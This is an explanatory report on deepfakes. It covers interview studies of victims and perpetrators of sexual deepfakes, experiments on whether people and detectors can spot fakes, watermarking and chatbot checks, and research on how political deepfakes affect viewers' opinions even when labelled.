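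Some of the harm came from people believing the images. Someone set up a fake account in Taylor's name on OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content, and posted her face on another woman's naked body. One of her managers followed the account. When she told him it was fake, he said he had assumed it was a side hustle. Ashanti worried that an employer would find an image during a background check, and wondered how she would explain it.

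In other cases, the harm came before anyone else had decided whether to believe the image. A stranger emailed Poppy a link to a website, where she found a sexual image of herself. She never learned who the sender was. She described seeing "something of me that wasn't me" and said she felt violated and exposed.

A threat alone could cause distress. Eight of the 15 victims had faced a threat to make a sexual deepfake, and seven had faced a threat to share one. Zara, whose friend had threatened her, described severe anxiety from the "constant potential for something like that being shared". Kim, who could neither prove that an image was circulating nor get it taken down, described a similar strain: "The unknown stuff kills you as much as the image that goes out."

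Flynn and colleagues regard the burden of proving that an image is fake as a harm distinctive to deepfakes. A woman whose ex-partner leaks a real photograph doesn't have to argue about whose body it shows. Stella's ex-partner sent her pornographic pictures with her head on them, insisted that they were of her and told her that nobody else would know. She dreaded having to convince a male police officer that they were fake. These women expected nobody to believe that the images were fake, whereas the liar's dividend depends on people readily believing that about a genuine video.

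Several victims changed how they lived. Kim left social media and group chats and became anxious about being in a room with people. Stella now sends photographs privately to people she trusts instead of posting them. Paige became suspicious of any partner who wanted a picture of her, and said she had been single for a very long time.

These women changed their behaviour after the abuse. Women who have never been targets may also post less out of fear, and *Deepfake Technology and Gender-Based Violence* cites research suggesting that women take steps to protect themselves online. The same review calls for more research on whether deepfakes silence women in public life, so it is too early to say how common this is. A few respondents in the ten-country survey advised others not to take nude photographs. That can prevent real images from being shared, but not deepfakes, because a nudify app needs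 only a clothed photograph.

The interviews can't show how typical these experiences are. Among victims of all forms of image-based sexual abuse in the ten-country survey, 61.4% reported at least one harm, most often to their mental health. The list of harms had no "no impact" option, and 74% of the 274 usable explanations from people who ticked "other" described no impact. An Australian man attributed his experience to "army boys who were having a laugh". People who agree to talk about abuse for an hour have probably found it more serious than he did, although Flynn and colleagues warn that the worst-affected victims may have been unwilling to take part.

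### What makers say

Two of the perpetrators described wanting revenge on a former partner. Jesse, angry that a relationship with an employee had ended, sent sexual deepfakes of her to WhatsApp groups at their workplace and to one that included her adult daughter. Eugene put fake images of his ex-partner on three dating apps and said that his ex, who had cheated on him, deserved it.

Other perpetrators talked more about the technology. Nova described a "God like buzz" from being able to create such a thing. Curiosity may explain why someone tries a nudify app, but it explains less well why all 10 perpetrators also shared the images they had made.

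Having an audience helps to explain why people shared sexual deepfakes. Louis had shared real intimate images as trophies, to show his friends whom he had slept with. When he shared deepfakes, he said, his friends admired his skill and asked how he had made them. Idris made sexual images of a male friend whom others were already teasing for "acting a bit gay". Seven of the 10 had also taken part in image-based sexual abuse with real pictures, so most of them were adding deepfakes to something they already did.

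Few of the perpetrators had thought much about the person in the picture. Deon belonged to an online group in which up to 20 people edited and circulated images from a woman's OnlyFans account. A couple of members objected, but most agreed that she was "fair game" because she had put the originals online. John said he and his friends had assumed the images would never reach the woman in them. None of the perpetrators had faced legal consequences.

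Ten perpetrators who agreed to talk to a researcher are unlikely to be typical. They may also have preferred to describe themselves as curious or funny rather than cruel. The victims' accounts are a partial check. They do mention men showing off to their friends, but also blackmail for money, which none of the perpetrators admitted to.

### How well worry, judgement and experience match

Women in the Crest survey were more worried than men about deepfakes, although men in the ten-country survey reported being targets at least as often. Among people who had experienced image-based sexual abuse, women were 1.69 times as likely as men to say that it had damaged their mental health, and men were more likely to have found it funny or flattering. Women's greater worry makes sense if they are thinking about how bad the abuse would be as well as how likely it is.

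Public moral judgement matches victims' accounts more closely on sharing sexual deepfakes than on making them without sharing them. Respondents are more forgiving of making a fake than of secretly filming someone, but Zara's friend frightened her badly just by threatening to make one. People also seem to condemn these images even when they aren't believable. Umbach and colleagues describe a 2021 study by Kugler and Pace, whose respondents considered making and posting deepfake pornography highly harmful even when it was labelled as fake.

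The public and the victims disagree more about how serious the harm is. Most of Crest's respondents rated being the victim of a sexual deepfake as less harmful than other listed offences, such as phone theft and scams. That is hard to reconcile with the accounts of Stella, who drank heavily, or Kim, who feared for her job with children. Science & Technology in Policing's *New Research Highlights Public Attitudes Towards Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfakes* suggests that underestimating the harm may discourage victims from reporting it. Three of the 15 Australian victims had tried to report it. The police told Talia to delete the photo and Kim to change her phone number.

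Some victims played down the harm themselves. Talia and Ashanti pointed out that nobody had physically hurt them, and Talia said this made her question whether the person responsible was really bad. They seem to have judged harm much as the public does, giving bodily injury more weight than humiliation or fear.

The victim's identity also affects how much harm people see. Flynn and colleagues describe a study by Eaton and others in Australia, the US and the UK. Participants thought male victims suffered less than female victims, and Black women less than white or Asian women. The Crest ranking may also depend on whom respondents had in mind. Someone picturing a prank at a stag party could sensibly rate it below losing a phone, but would probably answer differently after hearing about Taylor and her manager.

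## Tests of whether people can spot deepfakes unaided

Researchers can check whether the confidence people express in polls is justified by showing them a mix of real and fake clips and asking which are which. Across tests, people get from about half to 85% of the answers right, and much of that variation comes from which clips the researchers chose.

### How researchers score the answers

In the standard test, people see one clip at a time and answer "real" or "fake". Many papers then report the percentage of correct answers, which is easy to understand but doesn't show whether people lean towards one answer. If half the clips are fake, someone who calls every clip fake scores 50%, and so does someone who calls every clip real, even though the first person distrusts all genuine footage and the second believes every fake.

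Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate how well a person tells fake from real (sensitivity) from how readily the person answers "fake" (response bias). They need two numbers for this. The hit rate is the share of fakes that the viewer calls fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real clips that the viewer calls fake. Sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

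The function z turns a proportion into a position on the bell curve, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A viewer who calls 84% of the fakes and 16% of the real clips fake has a d′ of about 2, which is good. A viewer who answers "fake" equally often to both has a d′ of 0, however often that is. Response bias is:

c = −½[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A positive c means that the viewer leans towards "real", and a negative c means a lean towards "fake".

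Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, tested 87 people with 36 short silent clips, half of them real stock or archive footage and half AI-made. Google's Veo 3 made six of the AI clips from text descriptions, a second system made six by animating still pictures, and a third made six by extending real footage beyond the edges of the frame, a technique called outpainting. People could replay a clip as often as they liked, and nobody told them how many were AI-made.

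They recognised 79% of the animated stills, 49% of the outpainted clips and 43% of the clips made from text. The three sets are the same size, so the hit rate is simply their average, 57%. They also recognised 64% of the real clips, which makes the false-alarm rate 36%. That gives:

d′ = z(0.57) − z(0.36) = 0.176 − (−0.358) ≈ 0.53

c = −½(0.176 − 0.358) ≈ 0.09

A d′ of 0.53 is only slightly better than guessing. For the Veo 3 clips alone it falls to 0.18, because viewers called 43% of them and 36% of the real clips AI-made. The exact figure could easily be different in another test, since this one used only six Veo 3 clips and its designers picked the best of several attempts.

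Viewers in the study by Sarfraz and colleagues leaned slightly towards calling clips real, although the paper concludes that they had a general bias towards assuming clips were AI-made. They called 36% of the real clips AI-made and 43% of the AI clips real. Overall, they answered "AI" for about 46% of the clips, when 50% were AI-made. The small positive c reflects the same lean towards "real".

The claim is more accurate for nature scenes. Viewers called about 52% of the real nature clips AI-made, compared with about 28% of the real film and history clips if each theme had the same number of clips. This difference helps explain why the paper found outpainting easiest to detect in nature scenes (61%) and much harder to detect in historical ones (32%). Viewers were mostly just more willing to answer "AI" when they were looking at a landscape. They could barely detect outpainting in either case,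 with a d′ of about 0.2 for nature scenes and 0.1 for historical ones, calculated from the published averages.

### When most videos are real

In these tests half the clips are fake, but in an ordinary social media feed most videos of people are probably real. That makes a "fake" answer much less trustworthy, even from the same viewer. Lewis, Vu and colleagues (2023), in *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, set out the calculation using Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of all videos that are fake, h the hit rate and f the false-alarm rate, then the chance that a video is fake, given that the viewer calls it fake, is:

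hp / [hp + f(1 − p)]

Suppose 2% of videos are fake, so that 1,000 videos include 20 fakes and 980 real ones. Viewers like those in the 36-clip test would catch about 11 of the fakes, but they would also call about 353 of the real videos fake. Of the 364 videos they called fake, only 11 would be fake, or about 3%, compared with 2% of all the videos.

The 2% is an illustration, since nobody knows the real share, and it must vary a lot between a news site and a page that posts AI memes. If 20% of videos were fake, about 28% of the "fake" answers would be right. People scrolling through a feed probably also suspect fewer videos than study participants who are asked to look for fakes. But with 2% of videos fake and the same hit rate, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 36% to about 1.2% for half of the "fake" answers to be right.

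### Videos of people speaking

Silent clips remove many of the cues people normally use, such as how a politician sounds and whether that politician would say such a thing. Chen and Goh (2026) kept the sound on in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together*. They showed 195 people aged 21 to 40, mostly in their twenties, two real videos and two deepfakes each of public figures speaking. Participants recognised 72% of the deepfakes and 79% of the real videos.

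| Test | Fakes called fake | Real clips called fake | d′ | c | "Fake" answers that would be right if 2% of videos were fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarfraz and colleagues, Veo 3 clips | 43% | 36% | 0.18 | 0.27 | 2% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, all AI clips | 57% | 36% | 0.53 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Sarfraz and colleagues, animated stills | 79% | 36% | 1.16 | −0.22 | 4% |
| Chen and Goh | 72% | 21% | 1.39 | 0.11 | 7% |

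Sound and background knowledge probably explain part of the better result, but the choice of videos may matter as much. The deepfakes came from public sources such as YouTube, where some participants could have seen them before. The participants were also young and well educated.

Participants chose from a list of cues to explain each answer, but their choices are weak evidence of which cues help people spot deepfakes. People who had relied only on what they saw did very well on the deepfakes but were right in just one of eight cases on real videos, so they seem to have called nearly everything fake. Participants also chose their cues after answering, and someone who has already decided that a video is fake will naturally remember details such as a strange-looking mouth.

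People were about as confident when judging deepfakes as when judging real videos, even though their error rates differed. On a five-point scale, their average confidence was 3.57 for real videos and 3.56 for deepfakes.

In 2021, Köbis and colleagues found that people could not reliably detect deepfakes but believed they could. Neither raising awareness of the problem nor offering money improved their performance, according to a summary in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026). The same summary describes a 2022 study by Groh and colleagues, whose participants recognised real videos more often than deepfakes and tended to answer "real". A 2024 meta-analysis combined 56 papers on fake audio, images, text and video. Much of this research found that people did only slightly better than chance, but it tested fakes from generators that developers have since replaced,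 so it is more useful as a record of that period than as an estimate of how well people detect fakes today.

### One deepfake among five videos

The UK experiment by Lewis and colleagues came closer to ordinary viewing, because some participants didn't know to look for a fake. All 1,080 people in the analysis first watched a minute of a real interview with the actor Tom Cruise, to get used to his face and voice. One group then watched five more real videos of him. A second group watched four of those and a well-made deepfake. Afterwards, the researchers asked both groups whether anything had seemed out of the ordinary.

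Of those who had seen only real videos, 34.1% said they had noticed something odd, compared with 32.9% of those who had seen the deepfake. So the deepfake didn't make people more suspicious. Among those who had noticed something, the video they picked most often was a real one.

A third group watched the same videos as the second, but first read a short explanation of deepfakes and a warning that at least one of the five was fake. Only 21.6% picked out the deepfake and nothing else. Another 45% chose more than one video, and many of them may have included the deepfake, so the share who spotted it could be higher. Lewis and colleagues point out that success required judging all five videos correctly, which someone who is right about each video 65% of the time would do only 11.6% of the time (0.65⁵). By the same arithmetic, a 21.6% success rate corresponds to being right about each video about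 74% of the time, although the warning helped by ruling out the answer that all five were real.

People who chose a single video picked the deepfake 39.3% of the time, about twice the rate expected from random choice, but most still mistook a genuine video for the deepfake. Other experiments have directly tested whether warnings make people doubt genuine video more generally.

Neither confidence nor having heard of deepfakes before predicted who succeeded. In the groups without a warning, people who already knew about deepfakes were 11.6 percentage points more likely to report something odd, but the presence of a deepfake made no clear difference to how often they did so. Knowing about deepfakes seems to have made them more suspicious without making them noticeably better at detection.

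### Faces, generators and age

In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on face images from five generators and found that fakes from some newer generators were easier to spot than those from an older one. Before any training, people judging one image at a time were right about 57% of the time when the fakes came from StyleGAN2, a generator from 2020. They were right about 78% of the time with images made through GPT-5, and 89% with Stable Diffusion 3.5, released in 2024.

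The newer systems made fewer obvious mistakes, such as mismatched earrings or glasses that merge with the skin. But their faces often looked too perfect, like an advertisement, and people could notice that at a glance. StyleGAN2's mistakes were smaller and more local. Its fakes may also have looked more like the real photographs beside them, because those photographs came from a Flickr collection that developers commonly use to train StyleGAN models.

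Kim and Kim found even better performance in an online test that ran from August 2025 to January 2026. The 1,664 participants each judged 20 portraits, half real and half made with ChatGPT-4o or Google's Imagen 3, and were right 85.2% of the time on average. On phones, they recognised 88% of the Imagen 3 portraits but only 80% of those from ChatGPT-4o, though both systems were current when the portraits were made. People found the test through social media and shared it as a game, so it probably attracted people who enjoy such tests and are good at them.

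These high scores don't carry over to other kinds of image. Writing for the research organisation Epoch AI in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports that American adults identified images from early Midjourney models about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues report that more than 12,500 people playing an online quiz made about 287,000 judgements and got 62% right. They did best on portraits and struggled with landscapes, perhaps because people see faces all day, while few know what a particular hillside should look like.

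A portrait of a stranger isn't much like either kind of deepfake that people fear most. A political deepfake usually shows someone familiar in a situation that viewers can check against the news, and none of these tests included a sexual deepfake.

Age made a large difference in Kim and Kim's test. Accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age on phones and 0.2 points on computers, so a 40-year age gap meant a difference of about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. Small screens may make the task harder, but people chose their own devices, so phone and computer users may have differed in other ways. People aged 18 to 24 also did better than older groups in the study by Guo and colleagues.

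The Tom Cruise experiment found the reverse. Each extra ten years of age was associated with a 3.3-point higher chance of picking out only the deepfake. The scoring might explain this, because wrongly flagging one real video was enough to fail, and younger people were more likely to find something odd whatever they had watched. An older person who suspected fewer videos could score higher without being better at spotting deepfakes.

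Confidence is also an inconsistent predictor of performance. More confident people did no better in the Tom Cruise experiment, but they did better in Kim and Kim's test. Participants in that test rated their confidence after finishing, when they may have had a fair idea of how hard they had found it.

Training can help, at least with faces. Guo and colleagues gave some participants a short video and five practice questions about the flaws of one generator. For StyleGAN3, this raised accuracy on single images from 65% to 79%, though outside an experiment nobody tells viewers which generator to prepare for. More general training, covering all five generators, lowered accuracy on Stable Diffusion 3.5 images from 88% to 81%, perhaps because people looked for details such as earrings and overlooked the images' overall polish. Accuracy had not fallen significantly five months later, although one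 part of that follow-up reused the same pictures. Every participant received some training, so the study can't separate its effect from that of practice.

### Automated detectors

Developers build a detector by training a program on many real and fake clips until it learns statistical differences between them. It can then pick up traces that no person would see, but those traces may be specific to the generators in the training set. Guo and colleagues note that detectors often perform worse on clips from a new generator, or on files that have been compressed or edited, as most shared videos are.

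*Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026) compared ten detectors with 271 people on the same silent five-second clips. Scores are AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher "fake" score than a randomly chosen real clip, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. People scored 93.1% on average, and the best detector scored 72.5%. On clips from one newer generator, AniFaceDiff, people scored 99%, and the detectors ranged from 41% to 56%.

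The researchers averaged the ratings for each clip, which works out to about 17 people per clip. Averaging cancels out many individual mistakes, so the 93.1% is a result for a small group rather than for one person. The detectors used designs published between 2018 and 2023. The comparison is good evidence that older detectors fail on newer fakes, but it is weak evidence about the best detectors of 2026, and even weaker evidence about one person watching alone on a phone.

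The paper also gives the human participants a d′ of 7.01, which is misleadingly high. A d′ that high should mean almost no errors, yet the crowd missed about 29% of the fakes, and more than half of those from the most advanced group of generators. The figure appears to result from the crowd making no false alarms. Because z(0) is minus infinity, researchers have to replace a false-alarm rate of zero with a small positive number, and the published figures are consistent with a replacement of about one in ten billion. A common correction, which counts half a false alarm among the 40 real clips, would give a d′ of about 2.8, still a strong result for a crowd.

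### Watermarks and provenance records

Another approach is to mark AI-made files when they are created, so that nobody has to guess later. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the image or sound. A provenance record is information attached to the file about its origin and edits. Provenance records can also describe real photographs. An analysis for the California Assembly describes a state plan to label AI content as fake and much real content as real, and to display both labels online.

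Google's watermark, SynthID, is invisible and survives cropping and ordinary editing. On 7 October 2026, Google opened a website where anyone can upload an image or video and check for the watermark. The site recognises only content made with tools from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Novak, 2026, *Google Launches New Website to Detect AI Fakes*). A positive result is useful evidence that AI was involved, but a negative result cannot prove that a person made the file, because someone may have used a different tool (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*).

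That limits what such a checker can do for victims of sexual deepfakes. A reliable test could have helped Stella convince the police that her ex-partner's pictures were fake. But if he had used a nudify app that doesn't add one of these watermarks, the site would have found no watermark, and he could have presented that result as evidence that the pictures were real.

Positive results can be wrong or confusing as well. Full Fact (2026) reported in October that Google's detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although the politicians said they were not. Google then updated the tool. The politicians' word isn't proof, but the case shows how a detector could discredit a genuine picture. When fakes are rare, a larger share of flagged images will be real. For example, if 2% of images were fake, and a detector caught all of them but wrongly flagged 1%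 of real images, about a third of the images it flagged would be real.

The coverage of markings and detection tools depends on companies taking part. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since 2 August 2026, requires large AI developers to put machine-readable markings in the images, video and audio their systems make, and to offer a detection tool. Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* examined thirteen companies and found that the tools needed improvement. Compliance Week, citing the same investigation, reported that several platforms did not yet have a tool.

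### Asking a chatbot

Many people who are unsure whether a picture is real will ask a chatbot. Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, tested how well this works. Its researchers used AI tools to make false election images, video and audio, including a picture of someone stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a fake federal memo about ineligible voters. They then asked chatbots whether the material was authentic. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, reports that most chatbots got it wrong, even with images they had made themselves.

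The researchers repeated the image test after California's law took effect, and the chatbots still failed. Ahmed (2026), in *Chatbots Still Bad at Spotting AI-Generated Images Despite New Law*, says this is because most chatbots don't check for the digital labels that the law requires in the images. They judge by appearance, much as a person would. Human viewers had also lost one aid, the visible watermark that Gemini put on its images in the spring but no longer added in October.

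A chatbot can also mix a correct answer with a false one. Novak had Gemini create a picture of Donald Trump and the Texas politician Ken Paxton on a golf course with Grimace, the purple McDonald's character. When asked about it, Gemini answered that Grimace had been added to a real photograph of the two men. The whole picture was fake, and a user who had only wondered about Trump and Paxton would have come away more convinced that the photograph of them was real.

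Publishing a fact-check doesn't reliably stop chatbots from giving false information about fakes. Full Fact (2026) found in August that several chatbots gave false information about fake content circulating online, in some cases after Full Fact had published the correct answer.

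## Experiments on what a political deepfake does to viewers

A viewer who mistakes a political deepfake for real footage comes away with a false belief about what a politician said or did. The viewer may also think worse of the politician, or change their mind about a party or a policy. A deepfake can cause one of these effects without the others. In experiments so far, deepfakes have fooled a large minority of viewers and have often lowered opinions of the person shown, but there is little evidence that they change viewers' views on parties or policies.

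### Whether video fools more people than text

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger (2025) tested the common assumption that people will believe a video when they wouldn't believe the same claim in writing. In autumn 2020 they showed 5,724 Americans a mock Facebook feed with real news about that year's Democratic presidential primary. Some feeds also included an invented scandal about Elizabeth Warren, one of the candidates, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, a text story or a skit by an impersonator. Other feeds included an ordinary attack advertisement instead, or nothing extra.

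The video deceived 42% of the people who saw it, the audio 44% and the text 42%, differences small enough to be chance. The video also lowered people's ratings of Warren compared with seeing nothing, by about 4.5 points on a 100-point scale in an early draft of the paper that Nieman Lab covered. The drop was no larger than for the audio or text, within the margin of error, and no larger than for the attack advertisement.

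Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, got a different result with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation and made people less likely to say they would vote for the politician, while text alone did not. But cheapfakes did as much damage as deepfakes. The two experiments therefore had conflicting results on whether video is more harmful than text, and neither provides much evidence that AI makes a fake video more harmful.

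Most of the other evidence is closer to Barari's. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?* (Ching, Twomey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 22 studies and found only six that compared deepfakes with other kinds of misinformation. In four of them, deepfakes were no more credible than text, or no better at creating false memories. In the other two, people rated deepfakes as more credible and more vivid. One of the four was *Cheap Versus Deep Manipulation* (2024), by Michael Hameleers, a communication researcher at the University of Amsterdam. It also tested cheapfakes, and found neither kind of video more believable than the same disinformation in another form.

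Barari and colleagues then asked their respondents to pick out the deepfakes among eight news clips. Party loyalty affected how people judged the real clips more than how they judged the fakes. One real clip showed Barack Obama hinting at a post-election deal to the Russian president, and 50% of Republicans but only 20% of Democrats thought it was authentic. Another real clip showed Donald Trump urging Americans to be careful about COVID-19, and 81% of Republicans and 58% of Democrats thought it was authentic.

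People recognised some fakes much more easily than others. About 89% spotted a deepfake of Trump announcing his resignation, but only 21% spotted one of Hillary Clinton making an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan. In WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, Lucas argues that this limits the danger, because the more scandalous a deepfake is, the fewer people will believe it. This argument assumes that a deepfake has to be believable to do harm.

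### Doubted but still damaging

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with over 3,000 people in the United States and the Netherlands in 2021. Participants answered three surveys, the second two days after the first and the third three days after that. Some watched a genuine political speech and others watched a deepfake. In the American deepfake, Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic Speaker of the House, seemed to sympathise with the rioters who had broken into the US Capitol. In the Dutch one, the moderate Christian Democrat Sybrand Buma appeared to give an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

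In both countries, people found the deepfakes much less believable than the genuine speeches, but still rated the politicians lower after watching. Ratings fell most among people who had supported the politician; those who already disliked Pelosi or Buma could hardly rate them any lower.

Averages alone don't establish that people can see through a video and still be influenced by it. If 20 out of 100 viewers believe the video and rate the politician three points lower, while the other 80 disbelieve it and don't change their minds, the average rating falls by 0.6 points entirely because of the viewers who were fooled.

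A viewer can also distrust a video without suspecting that it is fake. An earlier study, *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate from Reality?* (Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber, 2025), analysed what 601 people wrote after watching a video of Pelosi. In one of the study's three deepfakes, she called for Republicans and Democrats to come closer together, as she had in real life. In the others, she attacked her own party or praised her opponents. The researchers asked only for people's thoughts, to avoid suggesting that the video might be fake.

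People who distrusted the plausible deepfake mostly thought Pelosi was being insincere. With the implausible ones, they also questioned whether the footage was authentic. A low believability score can therefore come from someone who is sure that Pelosi said the words but didn't mean them. That person might well think less of her too.

Even so, the most believable deepfakes are not always the most damaging. *Distorting the truth versus blatant lies* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,187 people in the same two countries. Participants found a plausible deepfake of a prominent Democrat more credible than implausible ones, but the implausible ones harmed the politician's standing more. People may have been influenced by something they didn't believe, or fewer may have believed the implausible deepfakes but those who did were much angrier. A fake remark about tax policy might fool nearly everyone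 without giving them a reason to change their opinion of the speaker.

The damage in the 2026 experiment did not extend to people's wider political views. Americans who watched a deepfake of Pelosi praising the rioters did not become more sympathetic to the riot. An early Dutch experiment, *Do Microtargeted Deepfakes Have Real Effects on Political Attitudes?* (Dobber, Metoui and colleagues, 2020), found a similar limit. Its deepfake lowered opinions of a politician, but opinions of the politician's party fell only in a small group the researchers had expected the message to offend most. These results make sense if people treat an offensive speech as information about the speaker. They are weaker evidence about deepfakes designed to change minds on a policy, which might show a trusted politician making a good argument for it.

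Fact-checks made people in the 2026 experiment even less likely to believe the deepfakes, but didn't repair the politicians' reputations. Warnings with general advice on spotting false news had almost no effect. Dan, by contrast, found that a journalistic fact-check greatly reduced the harm and sometimes removed it. This may be because people found the scandals alleged in Dan's fakes easier to believe, so a correction had more false belief to remove. Most people who saw the extreme speeches in the 2026 experiment already doubted them.

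By the end of the week, the damage had largely faded. This is some evidence against a sleeper effect, in which people remember a message but forget their reasons for discounting it, so it becomes more persuasive with time. Ching and colleagues had raised that possibility because none of the 22 studies in their review included a follow-up.

A deepfake released two days before an election could still be hurting its target when people vote, even if its effect fades within a week. Chesney and Citron worried about this timing. Opponents might also keep a video in circulation, and a second viewing increased the damage among the Americans. The fading matters for judging the danger, but a reader could easily miss it. Petrova (2026) mentions it towards the end of an article whose headline, *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, is only about the harm.

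### When a warning comes first

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested whether a deepfake can influence people who know that it is fake. In three experiments, they told people that a video was fake before showing it to them. They made the videos themselves so that nobody could have seen them before.

In the first two, participants read a short introduction to John Carter, a fictional local government official. Some then watched a minute of what looked like secret filming in a bar, in which Carter admitted taking a bribe. The researchers made this video by filming one actor and using face-swapping software to give him another actor's face. The control group watched the original footage with slot machine noise covering the incriminating words.

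Some participants first read a specific warning that the video was a deepfake, with a short explanation of the term. Afterwards, everyone rated whether Carter was guilty of a crime, from −3 ("definitely not") to +3 ("definitely yes"). The midpoint, 0, meant "impossible to say", which is the sensible answer when the only evidence is a fake confession.

In the second experiment, which had 275 American participants, the control group's average guilt rating was −0.29. People who saw the deepfake without a warning averaged 2.14, and those who had read the specific warning averaged 0.62. The video therefore raised the rating by 2.43 points without a warning and by 0.91 with one, so the warning removed about 63% of the effect.

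The exact percentages are uncertain because only 34 people saw the deepfake with the specific warning. But the same pattern appeared in all three experiments when Clark and Lewandowsky asked participants to explain their answers. The table gives the share of participants who thought the person was guilty and based that judgment at least partly on the video.

| Experiment | Control video | Deepfake, no warning | Deepfake, specific warning |
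|---|---|---|---|
| 1: bribe, 175 people in the US, 2022 | 12% | Not tested | 53% |
| 2: bribe, 275 people in the US, 2023 | 10% | 86% | 47% |
| 3: vegan influencer, 223 people in the UK, 2024 | Not tested | 88% | 56% |

The third experiment used a less serious subject and newer technology. In the deepfake, an invented vegan influencer, Amelia Palmer, confessed to her followers that someone had seen her eating meat. A generative system made it after training on a single three-minute video of an actor telling an unrelated story. Among viewers who received a warning, the average guilt rating was 1.04. There was no control group this time, so it isn't clear what people would have thought of Palmer without hearing the confession.

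The warning might have failed because people didn't believe it. Clark and Lewandowsky therefore looked separately at participants who had read the warning and agreed that the video was a deepfake. In the first experiment, these 52 participants gave an average guilt rating of 0.87, compared with −0.40 in the control group. In the second, the difference was smaller but still there.

That is better evidence than a comparison of averages, though these people may not all have known the video was fake. The group seems to include anyone who answered "maybe yes" when asked if it was a deepfake. Someone who thinks a confession may be fake still has some reason to suspect the man is guilty. The participants also sorted themselves into this group by their answers, so they might have differed from the control group in other ways.

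Clark and Lewandowsky also caution that some participants may have answered as they would about a film. People who watch a crime film will agree that a character is guilty, even though they know an actor is playing the part. John Carter was also a character, and participants had to imagine a world in which he was real but the video of him was fake. If some lost track of this, their answers don't show that a labelled deepfake would influence them in real life. The written explanations gave no sign of such confusion, but the researchers accept that they can't rule it out.

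In the first experiment, people who had read the warning also rated Carter as less suitable for public office than the control group did. Clark and Lewandowsky conclude that regulators should consider removing or prohibiting deepfakes as well as labelling them. Their experiments suggest that labels don't prevent all the harm, but they didn't compare labelling with removal, and a warning that reduces a video's effect by over half is still useful.

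### A fake witness

A deepfake can also damage a politician who isn't in it. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people in the UK. Participants read an account of an invented hit-and-run crash, which included a statement from a local politician, Christian Whittaker, about the state of the roads. Most then watched a deepfake of a woman on a podcast who said she had seen Whittaker at the wheel. The control group only read the account.

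As in the earlier experiments, a warning reduced the deepfake's influence but didn't remove it. People who had read that the video was probably a deepfake still thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty than the control group did. With about 250 people each, these groups were much larger than Clark and Lewandowsky's, so the result is less likely to be due to chance.

The researchers also tested whether a warning works better when viewers have another reason to distrust the witness. In the first experiment they gave her either a British or an Indian accent, because earlier research had found that people trust foreign accents less. Contrary to their expectations, the Indian-accented version made Whittaker seem guiltier, and viewers were less likely to think it was fake. Spearing and colleagues suggest that British viewers may notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is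 their own.

In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the witness either as a respected local doctor or as a publicity-seeking socialite with fraud convictions. This description affected the guilt ratings more than the warning did. The warning lowered the ratings less for the socialite than for the doctor, probably because viewers had already discounted much of what the socialite said. Even with the warning, the socialite's accusation had about half the effect of the doctor's accusation without one.

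Spearing and colleagues explain the accusation's persistence by arguing that people try to build a complete account of an event, and a correction leaves a gap in it. If the witness is fake, viewers no longer know who drove the car, so they may keep Whittaker in the story because they have no one to replace him with. This explanation would fit a crime with an unknown culprit better than Pelosi's speech, where nothing is left to explain once the video turns out to be fake. The accusation's persistence may also be partly due to the experiment's set-up, since participants who think they are reading a mystery will look for a culprit.

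Outside the laboratory, viewers' reactions to a deepfake may depend as much on who posts it as on who appears in it. *Perceived and Actual AI Deepfakes* (2026) analysed comments on a recording that an Israeli news presenter, Jonny Gould, posted in March 2024. In it, Sudan's army chief, Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, seemed to order soldiers to occupy civilians' homes. An investigation later found that the recording was AI-generated. Many commenters distrusted the post, but only 10.3% of the comments discussed the use of AI. Commenters mostly judged the post by its source and by whether it fitted their politics, and some who believed the recording rejected what Gould said about it. People who comment on a post about a war are likely to have strong views already, so other viewers might react differently.

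### Sexual deepfakes of politicians

The two main fears about deepfakes overlap when someone makes a sexual deepfake of a politician. *AI-Generated Explicit Deepfakes Damage Politicians’ Perceived Leadership Competence, Trustworthiness and Electoral Prospects* reports a survey experiment with 1,904 Americans. Researchers put AI-made images of an invented politician into a mock social media feed. The politician was a man for some participants and a woman for others, and the image was sexually explicit, private or neither.

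People who saw the fake explicit image liked the politician less. They rated the politician as less trustworthy, less competent and a weaker leader, and were less willing to vote for them.

The images did more damage to male politicians than to female ones, contrary to what the researchers expected. Viewers may have been quicker to see the woman as a victim and more likely to suspect that the man had taken or sent the picture himself. This explanation is only a guess, but it is worth testing because, if it is right, public awareness of this abuse protects some targets better than others.

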